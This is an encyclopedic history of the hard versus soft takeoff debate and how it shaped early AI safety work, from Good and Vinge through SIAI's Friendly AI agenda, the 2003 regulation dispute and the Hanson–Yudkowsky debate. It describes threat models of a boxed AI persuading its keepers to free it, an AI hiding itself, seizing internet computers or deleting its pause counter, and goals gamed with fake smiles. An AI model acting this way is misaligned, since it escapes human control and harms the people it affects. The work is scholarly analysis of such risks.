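# How the Hard Versus Soft Takeoff Framing Shaped Early AI Safety Research Agendas

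## What "hard takeoff" and "soft takeoff" meant

In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), a takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. A hard takeoff takes hours, days or weeks, with little or no warning. A soft takeoff takes years or decades, giving people time to observe and respond. Both terms circulated from the late 1990s in small online communities that discussed machine superintelligence, before any profession devoted to its dangers existed. Some members later founded or worked at the first organisations for AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm, and brought their expectations about takeoff to that work.

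Someone who expects takeoff to last a weekend has to solve the safety problems beforehand, while someone who expects it to last twenty years can leave part of the work until there are systems to experiment on. It is hard to establish whether researchers actually chose their problems on this basis, partly because they used "hard takeoff" and "soft takeoff" to mean several different things.

### From Good's loop to Vinge's hundred hours

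The reasoning behind both terms goes back to "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine," a 1965 paper by the British statistician I. J. Good. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

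If its premises hold, this argument shows that machines would keep designing better machines, but not how quickly. Suppose the first machine needs a year to design its successor. If every later generation needs half as long as the one before it, the total time is 1 + ½ + ¼ + … years, which never exceeds two years however many generations there are. If the design problems grow harder at the same rate as the designers improve, each generation still needs a full year, and twenty generations need twenty years. Good's premises are consistent with both cases, and much of the later dispute over takeoff is about how long each generation would take.

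Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, quoted Good's argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) and complained that Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. By "the Singularity" Vinge meant the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, after which existing models of the future would no longer apply. He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He described three possible routes to it besides AI: computer networks might "wake up", people might merge closely with their computers, or biologists might improve the human brain.

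Vinge argued for a quick transition by analogy. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection can test changes on living bodies. Humans can run "what if" trials in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such trials at far higher speed would open a similar gap between themselves and humans. Vinge expected a post-human era "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the event that triggered it, and he thought the event might surprise even the researchers responsible, who would believe they were only adjusting some parameters. He admitted that he had "only analogies to point to". The analogy supports the claim that faster thinkers would make faster progress, but it gives no particular reason to expect the transition to take days rather than decades.

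Five years later, Vinge sorted the possibilities under the names that lasted, "hard takeoff" and "soft takeoff". He did so in a discussion organized by the economist Robin Hanson. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* lists 34 people whom Hanson invited to comment on the idea, including Good, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler and a young AI theorist named Eliezer Yudkowsky. Thirteen sent comments, and Vinge replied to them. For two weeks in September 1998, anyone could then join in on the Extropians list, a mailing list for people who hoped to use technology to overcome ageing, death and the limits of human intelligence.

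In *Singularity: Vinge responds*, a message Hanson forwarded to the list on 16 September, Vinge (1998) offered a taxonomy "for planning purposes" with three outcomes: no singularity (or none that anyone can recognise), a hard takeoff, or a soft takeoff. Many mechanisms could produce each outcome. Vinge saw a high possibility of a hard takeoff if the route was AI. Intelligence amplification, his name for raising human ability with computers, might develop slowly and then become explosive. He also allowed for a "very gentle" version, which he called Metaman after Gregory Stock's book.

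He then ranked his own expectations, while calling it foolish to bet:

1. a "very hard takeoff with fine-grained distribution";
2. no singularity, because programmers never learn to manage the complexity of large software;
3. intelligence amplification, tied with Metaman.

Vinge thought the most likely outcome was abrupt and dispersed across a great many small networked systems. When he introduced the term "hard takeoff" to the list, it did not imply that one project would win. The top entry is easy to misread today because the term now usually suggests a single machine in a single laboratory.

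In a talk at the Accelerating Change conference, Vinge (2005) gave durations for both terms. A soft takeoff would take years, and people might even disagree about when it began and ended. A hard takeoff would take "perhaps less than 100 hours" and have no obvious precursors. He compared its onset to an avalanche or an earthquake, and thought it might be beyond any rational planning. It could come as the side effect of an innocent experiment, as an inadvertent marketing coup, or as the climax of a military arms race. His definition of a hard takeoff combines a short duration with an absence of warning, but does not explain why the two should always go together.

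### Loose usage on the list

Between those two statements, subscribers to the Extropians list used the words loosely. The meaning of the parent term, "singularity", had already drifted. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: What is the singularity?*, traced it from a mathematical function going to infinity, to the centre of a black hole, to a breakdown in people's ability to understand the future, and then back to infinities.

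Yudkowsky, who had by then helped to start the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), described two paths in *Re: making microsingularities* (2001). On the "fast path", AI passes a certain threshold and then "flashes off to superintelligence in relatively short order". On the "slow path", people build human-equivalent AI and it then stays at about that level for fifty years. He called the slow path silly and "screamingly anthropomorphic". But refuting a fifty-year plateau does not refute the takeoff that Vinge would describe in 2005, in which abilities rise steadily over some years. A reader who took Yudkowsky's two paths as the only choices would have thought the case for a hard takeoff was stronger than it was.

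Other subscribers drew the boundary differently. In *how shall the singularity take off?*, written in December, Jones (2001) called the hard takeoff perhaps the best-known model and looked for alternatives. He imagined an AI developing its next generation while a misguided lesser AI, a sort of machine Luddite, tried to stop it. He suggested the result might be a soft takeoff, so "soft" here describes a hard takeoff that meets resistance.

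The following April a subscriber described the hardest takeoff he knew of. In the last few minutes before the singularity, an AI writes all the remaining software without human guidance, then moves every sentient being into a simulation so smoothly that nobody notices. His description included a rather sinister outcome, although the term was supposed to measure speed. Yudkowsky (2002) answered in *Re: singularity logic loop* that any true superintelligence could do this, but that doing it to unwilling people would violate Friendliness, his standard for an AI whose goals are and remain beneficial.

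A month later Robert Bradbury doubted that a hard takeoff was possible "at least in the physical realm". Leitl (2002), in *Re: Post Singularity Earth*, conceded kinetic limits to growth, but replied that exponential processes build up quickly and that it would "not take many years to dim the Sun". Both men were separating how fast a machine's intelligence might grow from how fast it could rearrange matter, a distinction absent from Vinge's hundred hours.

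### Four questions in two words

The confusion continued after the list ended. The reference entry on AI takeoff at the discussion site LessWrong describes a hard takeoff as abrupt and local, taking "minutes, days, or months", with the AI gaining power without human control. That range includes both Vinge's hundred hours, or about four days, and a period of a few months, which would leave time for governments to meet. In *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, Barnett (2020) reports that when he asked people what they meant by a slow or a fast takeoff, their answers were often quite different from what he had assumed. He catalogued about a dozen definitions. Some, like Bostrom's, use clock time, and others, like that of the AI researcher Paul Christiano, use economic growth.

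Writers also measure takeoff from different starting points. A report from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy focuses on the period from AI that is below human level but already has enormous consequences to AI that could easily do every task. It notes that Bostrom's measure runs from human-level AI to superintelligence. One forecaster could therefore say takeoff will last ten years and another one week, and both could be right about the same future.

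Treating speed, continuity, concentration and warning as separate questions clears up most of the confusion. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project to map disagreements about AI risk, makes a similar division, with separate entries for an intelligence explosion, a jump in ability around human level, economic growth and the distribution of AI among many systems.

*Speed* refers to how long the passage takes. An AI might reach human level in March and surpass every research laboratory on Earth by Christmas, improving a little each week along a curve that forecasters drew five years earlier. That takeoff would be fast by most standards, but it would contain no jump and would surprise nobody who had seen the curve.

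Barnett defines a *continuous* takeoff as one roughly in line with what people would expect from extrapolating past progress. A slow takeoff can still include a sharp discontinuity. Suppose a new training method turns a mediocre program into a competent engineer overnight, but every further gain has to wait for a new generation of chip factories, and superintelligence arrives thirty years later. Barnett acknowledges a weakness in the definition, which is that what counts as a jump depends on which period one extrapolates from. A forecaster who extrapolated from the eighteenth century would have missed the industrial revolution.

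*Concentration* is the question of whether one project pulls away from the rest or many advance together. Forty firms that bought the same chips, read the same papers and hired one another's staff might double their combined output every three months, with none of them ever more than a few weeks ahead. That growth would be faster than any in economic history, but it wouldn't produce a single winner. According to Barnett, Hanson held a similar view. He thought that machine intelligence could make the economy double on a timescale of months, but rejected the idea that one AI project would outstrip the rest of the world. People often classed his view as "slow takeoff", mistaking a claim about concentration for one about speed.

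*Warning*, finally, is what people can see beforehand, and it depends on who is looking. If a secret government laboratory took eight years to bring a system from human level to superintelligence, the takeoff would be soft for its staff, but everyone else would have no warning until the announcement. People may also have plenty of warning but no time to use it. *Soft-hard takeoff*, a set of notes on an exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano, considers a world in which it becomes obvious, well before the dangerous stage, that AI will transform everything, but people do not necessarily get time to try different approaches to safety.

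"Hard takeoff" combines four claims, and someone who uses the term without qualification asserts all of them but may have an argument for only one. Each claim has a different consequence for research. If takeoff is fast, researchers can't correct mistakes along the way. If it is discontinuous, tests on current systems may reveal little about later ones. If power is concentrated in one system, that system's goals matter more than the laws and markets that might hold many systems in check. If takeoff comes without warning, that is a reason to start research before there is public concern or much funding.

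### Where the argument took place, and how to test its influence

A few organizations and forums recur in this history. SIAI, created in July 2000 according to Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity*, set out to build a safe superintelligence and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Much of the early argument about its plans took place on SL4, a mailing list for advanced discussion of the singularity. One message in the SL4 archive, *Paths to the Singularity*, describes an extreme form of takeoff without warning, in which the new intelligence chooses to stay hidden at first and humans see only several revolutionary technologies maturing at once. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which Bostrom directed at Oxford from 2005 to 2024, brought such questions into a university. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about takeoff on the blog Overcoming Bias in 2008, and they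 and colleagues later collected the posts as a book.

Members of these places believed in a hard takeoff, but that does not show that the belief led them to the problems they worked on. Researchers' choices also depend on their training, their funders and the technology of the day. In 2000, no AI system was capable enough to be a good subject for safety experiments, so a believer in soft takeoff might well have turned to theory too. Interest in a problem can also lead to the belief, since a person who enjoys the problem may be easily persuaded by a forecast that makes it urgent.

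Two kinds of evidence that views on takeoff shaped research are stronger than a match between a researcher's beliefs and work. One is a document that derives its problems from an assumption about takeoff, which can be tested by removing the assumption and seeing whether the problems still follow. The other is a comparison between contemporaries who knew roughly the same things about AI, disagreed about takeoff, and chose different problems. Evidence against influence would be researchers who disagreed about takeoff but worked on the same problem, or a researcher who changed his mind about takeoff but not his work.

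Some of Vinge's arguments depend on a hard takeoff, and some don't. In 1993 he rejected Drexler's suggestion that people could confine a superhuman machine and use its results safely. He compared the machine to a person locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's time, he wrote, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. At that ratio, ten years of the prisoner's thinking take about five minutes of the masters' time. This argument depends on how fast the finished machine thinks, so it would be no stronger or weaker if the machine had taken thirty years to arrive. In 2005 Vinge favoured work on intelligence amplification, partly because it might let researchers keep up as events neared the runaway. That reason loses much of its force for anyone who expects no runaway.

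## The Singularity Institute's first agenda and the 2003 dispute over regulation

SIAI's first agenda was to build AI quickly. *The Plan to Singularity*, which Yudkowsky wrote in 1999 and 2000, called for a "seed AI" by 2010 and preferably by 2005. A seed AI is a program that starts out less intelligent than a human but can redesign itself repeatedly, using each gain in intelligence to make further improvements. He chose the dates because he feared that nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the molecular scale, might destroy humanity first.

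*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), the institute's first full account of how to make such a machine safe, appeared in June 2001. In some 280 pages, it explains how to design an AI that stays Friendly however intelligent it becomes. Yudkowsky ruled out any method that needs the AI to remain limited or to believe something false, since such a method might work well for a while and then fail completely. He also listed his assumptions about takeoff in a table, so readers can check how much of the agenda depends on them.

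### Designing for a hard takeoff

Yudkowsky thought that caution meant different things for forecasters of AI and designers of Friendly AI, as it does for the forecaster and the engineer of a toll bridge. A cautious forecaster of the bridge's revenue assumes half the expected traffic, while a cautious engineer assumes ten times the expected traffic, most of it in fifteen-ton trucks. Yudkowsky set the AI forecasters' cautious assumptions beside nearly opposite ones, which he called conservative for Friendly AI. The right-hand column here explains what each of these requires of a designer.

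| Cautious forecast | Conservative assumption for Friendly AI | What the designer has to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-improvement is slow and needs human help | The AI redesigns its own mind quickly, with no human input during the change | Put whatever guides a redesign into the AI beforehand |
| Takeoff starts near human-level intelligence | A self-modifying program without general intelligence can start it | Put safeguards into primitive systems too |
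| Slow takeoff: months or years to pass the human level | Hard takeoff: weeks or hours to superintelligence | Do without time for diagnosis and repair |
| The AI's intelligence and outlook change a little | They change drastically | Make the goals survive a change in the concepts that express them |
| The AI needs human cooperation to succeed | The AI has its own advanced nanotechnology | Avoid relying on trade, threats or bargaining |
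| Someone can pull the plug on a faulty first version | One non-recoverable error is too many | Make the AI able to correct its programmers' mistakes |

A list of approved behaviours could not meet these demands, because the programmers were bound to get some of it wrong. Yudkowsky therefore focused mostly on what he called structure, meaning whatever makes an AI *want* to learn what Friendliness is. In one of his examples, a programmer types "You have been Fierndly" and then corrects herself. An AI that treats her keystrokes as the definition of good behaviour has learned a nonsense word, but one that treats them as evidence of what she meant can discount the slip. Later it can learn to discount her errors of fact, then her errors of moral reasoning, and finally errors in the design of its own goal system. The programmers would have to install this last ability while they could still change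 the AI from outside.

Some of this agenda is less urgent without a hard takeoff. If operators can switch off each version and spend a year repairing it, fewer errors are non-recoverable, so less has to be right on the first attempt. Operators can also make some of the corrections that Yudkowsky wanted the AI to make itself. But even if a machine took thirty years to become superintelligent, its understanding of the world would still change drastically, and its goals would have to survive those changes.

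Yudkowsky matched the amount of safety work to the expected takeoff. SIAI meant to build an AI that would reach superintelligence, so he wanted the institute to install every safeguard two or more steps before the AI needed it, including the last tenth of the functions that take nine-tenths of the effort. For a commercial project that expected to reach superintelligence eventually, he recommended staying one step ahead and teaching the tenth of the moral content that had nine-tenths of the effect. Takeoff was not the only reason for the difference, because companies also had less money and freedom to devote to Friendliness.

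He wrote that he pictured an "ultrarapid takeoff" because he thought it "actually the most likely scenario", not only because it was the worst case. His default was a single seed AI that gains nearly absolute physical power. A second table of his suggests that the forecast mattered more than the bridge analogy implies. In it, he listed a single AI as the *easy* assumption, and many AIs with different goals, any one of which could do severe damage, as the conservative one. His default scenario still assumed a single AI, following his forecast over engineering caution.

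### Controlled ascent

A hard takeoff might become possible before anyone had finished making the AI Friendly. The timing depends on the available computing power and the AI's skill at rewriting its own code, and neither is connected to how much the programmers have taught it. Yudkowsky thought delay would make this problem worse, because the longer researchers took to build AI, the more computing power they would have when they succeeded. A less intelligent program could then take off, and it would improve faster.

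Yudkowsky's cautionary example was Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that invented rules of thumb and could improve them. He wrote that when Lenat first ran it, the only safeguard was that a hard takeoff happened to be impossible. By contrast, the Manhattan Project physicists had calculated the risk of igniting the atmosphere, which was allegedly three in a million.

Yudkowsky's remedy was a "controlled ascent", in which the AI pauses while its programmers catch up. In a primitive system this takes little more than a counter. Suppose the program makes 1,000 improvements to itself on a normal day, counting each new rule or successful adjustment. From time to time the programmers look it over and press a key to validate everything up to that point. The safeguards respond to the number of improvements that nobody has validated:

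- at 10,000, the system can send the programmers an early alert;
- at 50,000, it stops pursuing self-improvement and calls them;
- at 51,000, it saves its state and shuts down.

The margin of 1,000 allows for learning that continues automatically after the halt. The program checks the counter at every improvement, since a fast machine could improve a great deal in an hour. If the whole team takes a two-week holiday, about 14,000 improvements accumulate and the program keeps running. If the rate jumps to 10,000 an hour, the programmers have to validate within five hours or the program stops.

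A smarter AI might notice that something had switched off its self-improvement and try to fix the fault. For that stage, Yudkowsky wanted the AI to have pausing as a goal, on the grounds that too much improvement without outside guidance might make it less Friendly later. An ordinary shutdown routine, set at 51,050, would serve as a backup.

Yudkowsky acknowledged several weaknesses. The counter tracks only the number of improvements, so it would miss a takeoff that consisted of a few profound ones. It would also miss an AI that reached general intelligence within its first 50,000 improvements. The AI might delete the counter, innocently mistaking it for a bug. After a shutdown, the programmers would have to finish a great deal of safety work without the AI's help. An AI that fully understood why it should pause would in most cases already have enough Friendly structure to survive a takeoff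 of any speed, so the feature is useful mainly for AIs that can accept the reason without fully understanding it. Even then, it works only until the AI can predict everything its programmers would tell it. Yudkowsky called the programmed version a makeshift and wrote that he would be "dreadfully, dreadfully nervous" during a controlled ascent.

Like the thresholds for AI research ability in present-day companies' safety plans, the counter ties a pause to signs that an AI is speeding up its own development. But a project that leads its rivals by one month cannot pause for two, and no programmer can fix that problem alone. Yudkowsky accepted this and concluded that the shorter the lead, the faster the controlled ascent had to be. The method could therefore soften a hard takeoff only for a project that was comfortably ahead.

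### The case against regulation

A law that bound every project might have provided the time, but Yudkowsky had opposed the idea from the start. In *The Plan to Singularity*, he wanted supporters to fight attempts to regulate AI and to evade the rules if they passed. He thought some laws might force the project to move to Australia or, if necessary, China.

Yudkowsky gave fuller reasons in 2001. He argued that the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were the most likely to handle Friendliness well. A committee would enforce whatever sounded plausible to its members, which he expected to be an unbreakable command like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. Such a command assumes an AI that wants to disobey. Legislators would see his own proposals as loopholes, including his proposal that an AI treat its programmers' statements as evidence.

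He also doubted that anyone could enforce a good rule. An inspector can check whether a device encrypts its blueprints, but can't easily check whether programmers have been honest with themselves about their reasons. He compared such a rule to a law requiring programmers to write modular code, which people who didn't understand the idea would follow by writing code that only looked modular. He allowed that a review board might do some good if there were so many leading projects that at least one was less competent than the board.

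Yudkowsky thought a ban even less workable. The computer scientist Bill Joy had argued in 2000 that "we" should give up certain technologies, including AI. Yudkowsky answered that no such "we" existed. He argued that computing power would keep growing under any ban and would bring AI within reach of defiant nations, then of factions, and then of a lone hacker in a basement. He instead recommended "selective support", which meant choosing the technology one wants to come first and speeding it up, in practice by supporting SIAI.

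Most of this has little to do with the speed of takeoff. Judges would have difficulty recognising a Friendly design in a slow takeoff too, though regulators would then have years to learn from smaller failures. The argument from bright researchers is also hard to reconcile with another part of the same work. Yudkowsky expected that as computing power grew, building AI would come to require much less brilliance than making it Friendly. After that, being first would be weak evidence of a team's competence in safety. His solution was to get Friendly AI built soon after AI became feasible.

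### The exchange of May 2003

Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, attacked this position on SL4 and on a second mailing list about general AI. In his 9 May *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard, 2003), he argued that ignoring politics was SIAI's fundamental error. He expected the most powerful AIs to run on five-billion-dollar computers owned by corporations and governments, not on researchers' five-thousand-dollar desktops. He argued that these owners would give the AIs their own values, which meant profit or military power, and that only a strong public movement could get governments to prevent this. He also complained that the institute's guidelines left words such as "valid" and "good" undefined and did not specify which values would guide the AI's learning before it became superintelligent.

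Yudkowsky (2003) answered the next day in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*. He was worried that people would destroy the world by accident, not on purpose, since few wanted to. He attributed six assumptions to Hibbard and rejected them all. Three were about how AI would develop: that it would be a tool that amplifies its users' short-term goals, that its power would be proportional to its computing resources, and that it would develop gradually across society, with no hard takeoff and no "first" AI. The other three were about control: that anyone can give an AI whatever morality they like, that government workers can tell from a design whether it is safe, and that citizens could usefully vote on the choices at stake.

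He then said he was concerned only with AIs that "go FOOM, as in a hard takeoff". Programs that belonged to powerful organisations and had major social effects, but could not rapidly improve themselves, were "not the kind of AI I worry about", and he might write off the disputes over them "as ordinary politics".

Hibbard replied on 11 May that he had never claimed safe AI would be easy, and that government workers already regulated nuclear power although nobody thought it was simple. He also proposed an alternative to SIAI's designs, in which an AI would start with simple learned values, recognising and promoting human happiness. Experience would elaborate these values, much as a baby's attachment to warmth, milk and smiles grows into a rich love for its mother.

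On 23 May Ben Goertzel, an AI developer who took part in the discussion, suggested that the key division was between people who found a hard takeoff reasonably likely and people who expected to approach true AI gradually, which would make regulation and careful peer review relevant. In his view, Hibbard was exploring safeguards for a soft takeoff, while much of what SIAI said suited a hard one. Goertzel expected a "semi-hard takeoff", which he did not find very reassuring.

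Hibbard accepted the point about timing in his answer of 26 May. He thought the first intelligent machines might be decades away, because no current research was making progress on connecting words to sensory experience. He expected the singularity to come years or decades after that, because technical problems would remain and even a superintelligent machine would need long experience to acquire good judgement. In the meantime, machines would start to surprise people, the public would become frightened, and politicians would act. He conceded that if everything happened too fast for government to respond, there was no need to worry about regulation "because it will be too late". He also thought regulation would be counterproductive in 2003, when no machine was close to real intelligence.

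Yudkowsky then asked for one specific, enforceable rule that would improve the odds, and said that no advocate of regulation had yet been able to name one. Hibbard drafted a rule on 29 May. It required any machine that could learn and perform at least N operations a second to have human happiness as its only initial value. He guessed that N might be 10^15, about 25 times the speed of the large supercomputer he cited as an example. Under the strict version of the rule, only a government project could develop such machines. A looser version would license other projects and put inspectors on their design teams. Powerful chips would detect when they were part of a large cluster and stop working without an inspection certificate, and an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency would coordinate inspections.

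Hibbard acknowledged that he had no experience of regulation and listed cases that would defeat his plan, including a project that reached human-level intelligence with only 10^11 operations a second. His computing threshold is now outdated, because a single data-centre chip can exceed 10^15 operations a second at the low precision used in AI. But the draft answered the objection that nobody could name a rule, and its main measures, controlling chips and inspecting large computing sites, did not require officials to understand an AI's mind.

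The required value was much easier to attack. As Hibbard quoted him the next day, Yudkowsky objected that an AI trained to produce happy faces and voices could satisfy that goal with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". The AI would appear to work for as long as it lacked the power to replace people. Hibbard replied that any intelligent mind would learn that human happiness involves family, freedom, health and friends. But an AI could understand this and still pursue whatever its training had actually rewarded. Hibbard's better reply was that the same objection applied to any values defined by things an AI can observe. SIAI had no finished alternative. Years of good behaviour during a slow takeoff would not settle the dispute either, because Yudkowsky predicted that a faulty AI would behave well while it was still weak.

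They disagreed more deeply about politics. Yudkowsky wrote on 29 May that there was "no divine right of democracy" and that Congress could not understand how little it knew. Hibbard thanked him for his honesty and said that everyone would have to decide whether to trust their elected representatives or SIAI.

Goertzel's diagnosis explains part of this quarrel. Both men granted that the role of politics depended on the kind of takeoff: Hibbard said that a fast one would make regulation too late, and Yudkowsky said that AI without rapid self-improvement might be a matter for ordinary politics. This is good evidence that their expectations about takeoff affected which problems they took up. But they also disagreed about how intelligence works, whether officials could judge a design, and how far to trust voters, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of those expectations. In 2010, in *The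 Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Goertzel still complained that he had not found a clear logical argument for the institute's view of the danger and had to piece one together himself.

### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, written a year after the exchange, Yudkowsky (2004) revised his account of what a Friendly AI should aim for. He proposed that the AI should work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and act where those wishes agree. He meant this as a starting point that people's extrapolated wishes could then replace.

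He divided Friendly AI into three tasks. He thought keeping a goal fixed while an AI modifies itself, later the subject of much of MIRI's mathematics, was "relatively straightforward" in theory. Choosing something nice for the AI to do was harder, and designing a framework for the goal that did not accidentally wipe out humanity was hardest. His example of such an accident was an AI that learns to make people smile and fills the solar system with tiny smiley faces. The young AI in this plan resembled the one in a controlled ascent. If people's wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate, it would call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess.

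He proposed to prevent a political fight over the AI by having it consult everyone's wishes, so that nobody would gain by seizing control of its starting instructions. He considered well-meaning university and corporate researchers a greater danger than terrorists, because they were far more likely to build an AI first and their mistakes would be just as deadly.

Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, found the new theory clearer but thought it still discounted politics before the singularity. It seemed to offer no path to safety unless SIAI finished ahead of Google, IBM, Microsoft and the US Department of Defense. If SIAI did lead, he expected the government to take over the project. He cited the computer scientist George Davida, who applied to patent an encryption device in 1977. By Hibbard's account, the government would not let Davida publicise the work.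 Hibbard also asked what would happen if the AI found no agreement among people's wishes and shut itself down. However good the AI's goal was, nothing in the plan would stop somebody else from building a different AI.

### Vinge's proposal to aim for a soft takeoff

Yudkowsky treated the speed of takeoff as something an AI's design had to withstand, while Vinge thought people might be able to influence it. In his 2005 talk, Vinge called a hard takeoff "a Very Bad Thing" and a soft one a reason for hope, and he argued for intelligence amplification under the heading "Trying for a soft takeoff". He agreed with Yudkowsky that bans on research were probably futile. But he noted that thousands of researchers were already working on amplification, many of them with no interest in the singularity, and that the internet could involve very many thoughtful people in the decisions.

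Vinge also reported his friend Mike Gannis's objection that humans carry millions of years of "bloody baggage" in their brains, and that machines designed from scratch might be much less destructive. Yudkowsky had argued similarly in 2001 that the tendency to abuse power came from human evolution and that other minds need not share it. Vinge accepted that the danger was real. He suggested encouraging public research, since nobody could ban secret military work, and spreading the benefits as widely as possible, because he thought humanity as a whole was already wiser than any individual.

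The proposal gave people something to do about takeoff besides prepare for it, but the case for it was thin. Vinge spoke of an "intuitive attractiveness" and admitted that amplification might not slow the transition at all.

### Does safety in a hard takeoff carry over to a soft one?

SIAI's agenda had a ready defence against anyone who expected a soft takeoff. Yudkowsky wrote that a minivan can cross a bridge designed for tanks, so a designer who prepares for a hard takeoff has also prepared for a soft one. This is mostly right as a claim about a single machine. An AI that stays Friendly with no time, help or outside check should not become dangerous when it has all three. Yudkowsky admitted, however, that engineers can make their assumptions so conservative that the problem becomes impossible to solve.

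He supported the focus on extreme cases with a rough calculation that even a 0.1 per cent chance of an AI with power over billions of people should weigh as much as the certainty of an AI that controls traffic for a few million drivers. The arithmetic is right, since a thousandth of six billion is six million. But a soft takeoff also ends in superintelligence and puts the same billions at risk, so a traffic controller is the wrong comparison for it. The calculation therefore gives no reason to prepare for a hard takeoff first.

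Preparing only for a fast takeoff also has a drawback, since it makes no use of the extra time a slow one would provide. *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, an essay on the institute's strategy, raised the possibility of an extended soft takeoff in which researchers could run safety tests on early general AIs or get their help with the theory, as Goertzel and a colleague had urged. The essay also offered a reasonable defense of the institute. Because its resources were limited and nobody else was working on a formal theory of Friendliness, the institute might do best to leave safety mechanisms for practical AIs to the people building them.

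Competition is a more serious problem for the minivan argument. In the hard takeoff that Yudkowsky expected, the first Friendly AI would become powerful enough to protect humanity from any that came later. In a soft takeoff, it might spend years as one AI among many, and its good behaviour would not make the others safe. Yudkowsky thought that Friendliness would take at most a tenth of the programming effort needed for the rest of an AI, so careless rivals would gain little by leaving it out. But he expected them to gain more once computing power became so plentiful that evolving an AI by brute force worked as well as designing one. He wrote that humanity might then survive ten leading projects, "but not a hundred".

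Owners' interests also matter more in a slow takeoff. Yudkowsky noticed that a company might not want its data-mining system to argue with the chief executive about layoffs. That preference would hardly matter in a takeoff that lasted a weekend, but over twenty years customers and shareholders could repeatedly choose more obedient systems, and a proven Friendly design might go unused. Making AI safe would then include deciding who may deploy which systems, which Yudkowsky had set aside as ordinary politics. Sotala, who was at MIRI, and Yampolskiy later surveyed the proposed responses to catastrophic risk from general AI. Regulation comes first in the list of the most promising medium-term proposals in the extract that Yampolskiy (2015) posted online.

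## The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate, 2008 to 2013

In 2003 Yudkowsky said he worried only about AI that could improve itself rapidly. Hanson later pressed him on why one such AI would outgrow everyone else, and they argued on Overcoming Bias between June and December 2008 and before a live audience in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange, with guest posts by Carl Shulman and James Miller and a summary by Kaj Sotala. "Foom" was Yudkowsky's word for a hard takeoff inside a single AI.

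According to Sotala, Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and have an almost unprecedented impact, and that someone should be working out how to make it friendly. They disagreed mainly about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1 per cent and Yudkowsky put it above 10 per cent. Yudkowsky's figure is only a lower bound, since he also wrote during the debate that a fast, local jump was likely.

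### Folding the curve in on itself

Yudkowsky started from what he called optimization, the ability to hit a small target in a large space of possibilities. Someone who jumbled the parts of a car at random would almost never get a vehicle, so anything that produces cars reliably has a lot of optimization power. Natural selection and human engineers both have this power. In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, he pointed out that both have worked with a nearly fixed method. Selection produced cats and butterflies, but cats did not improve natural selection. Sex and DNA were among the few products of evolution that changed how evolution worked, and evolution sped up after each of them. Scientists build on earlier discoveries, but with the same kind of brain as the first farmers.

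An AI that could rewrite its own code would not be limited to a fixed brain, as humans are. Yudkowsky compared the change to reinvesting the interest on a bond. An investor who sets the interest aside collects the same amount, m, every year, and has collected mt after t years. An investor who buys more bonds with the interest earns in proportion to the total already invested (dy/dt = my), so the total grows exponentially. Human knowledge already grows roughly exponentially, even though human brains stay the same. If a machine could also use its knowledge to build a better brain, Yudkowsky expected growth to be faster than exponential.

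Hanson doubted that a system's ability to rewrite itself would matter so much. A system might be able to change any part of its design and still lack the wisdom to make useful changes. He also checked the theory against the fossil record. Of five dramatic events in one list, from the first cells to the first many-celled animals, perhaps two involved a change in how evolution worked. Yudkowsky replied that he had never claimed other innovations must be small. He argued that history had gone this far without recursion, so adding it should make a large difference.

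Yudkowsky had other reasons to expect a jump, some of which did not depend on recursion. One was insight, a piece of knowledge that makes a whole class of problems easier to solve, as calculus did. He expected an AI's capability to jump when it understood the theory of AI well enough to rewrite the textbook.

Spare hardware was another reason Yudkowsky gave for expecting a hard takeoff. He imagined an AI running on a thousand processors and improving itself so slowly that its planned changes would take fifty years. It then takes over poorly defended computers on the internet. Even if 10,000 times the computing power makes it only ten times faster, the changes take five years instead of fifty, and every later improvement runs on all the new machines. He also thought existing chips were badly underused. A neuron fires perhaps a hundred times a second, while a 2008 processor performed two billion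 steps in that time, so the first programmers to get AI right might find that it thought far faster than they did.

Yudkowsky's evidence from biology was the gap between humans and chimpanzees. A chimpanzee's brain is about a quarter the size of a human's and has a similar anatomy, but four chimpanzees cannot do the work of one person. A few last changes to a mind might therefore matter enormously. He called this only a light suggestion, because the two lineages separated long enough ago for many complex changes to accumulate. Hanson's explanation was that humans had crossed a cultural threshold. With language and free hands, they could pass on what they learned, and chimpanzees could not copy enough of it to keep up.

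### Is a soft takeoff a narrow target?

Yudkowsky also argued that a soft takeoff would require a coincidence. He thought that once a system's improvements feed back into its ability to improve itself, the process should either peter out or explode. Only an exactly right law of diminishing returns would produce a soft takeoff, a narrow possibility he called a "keyhole".

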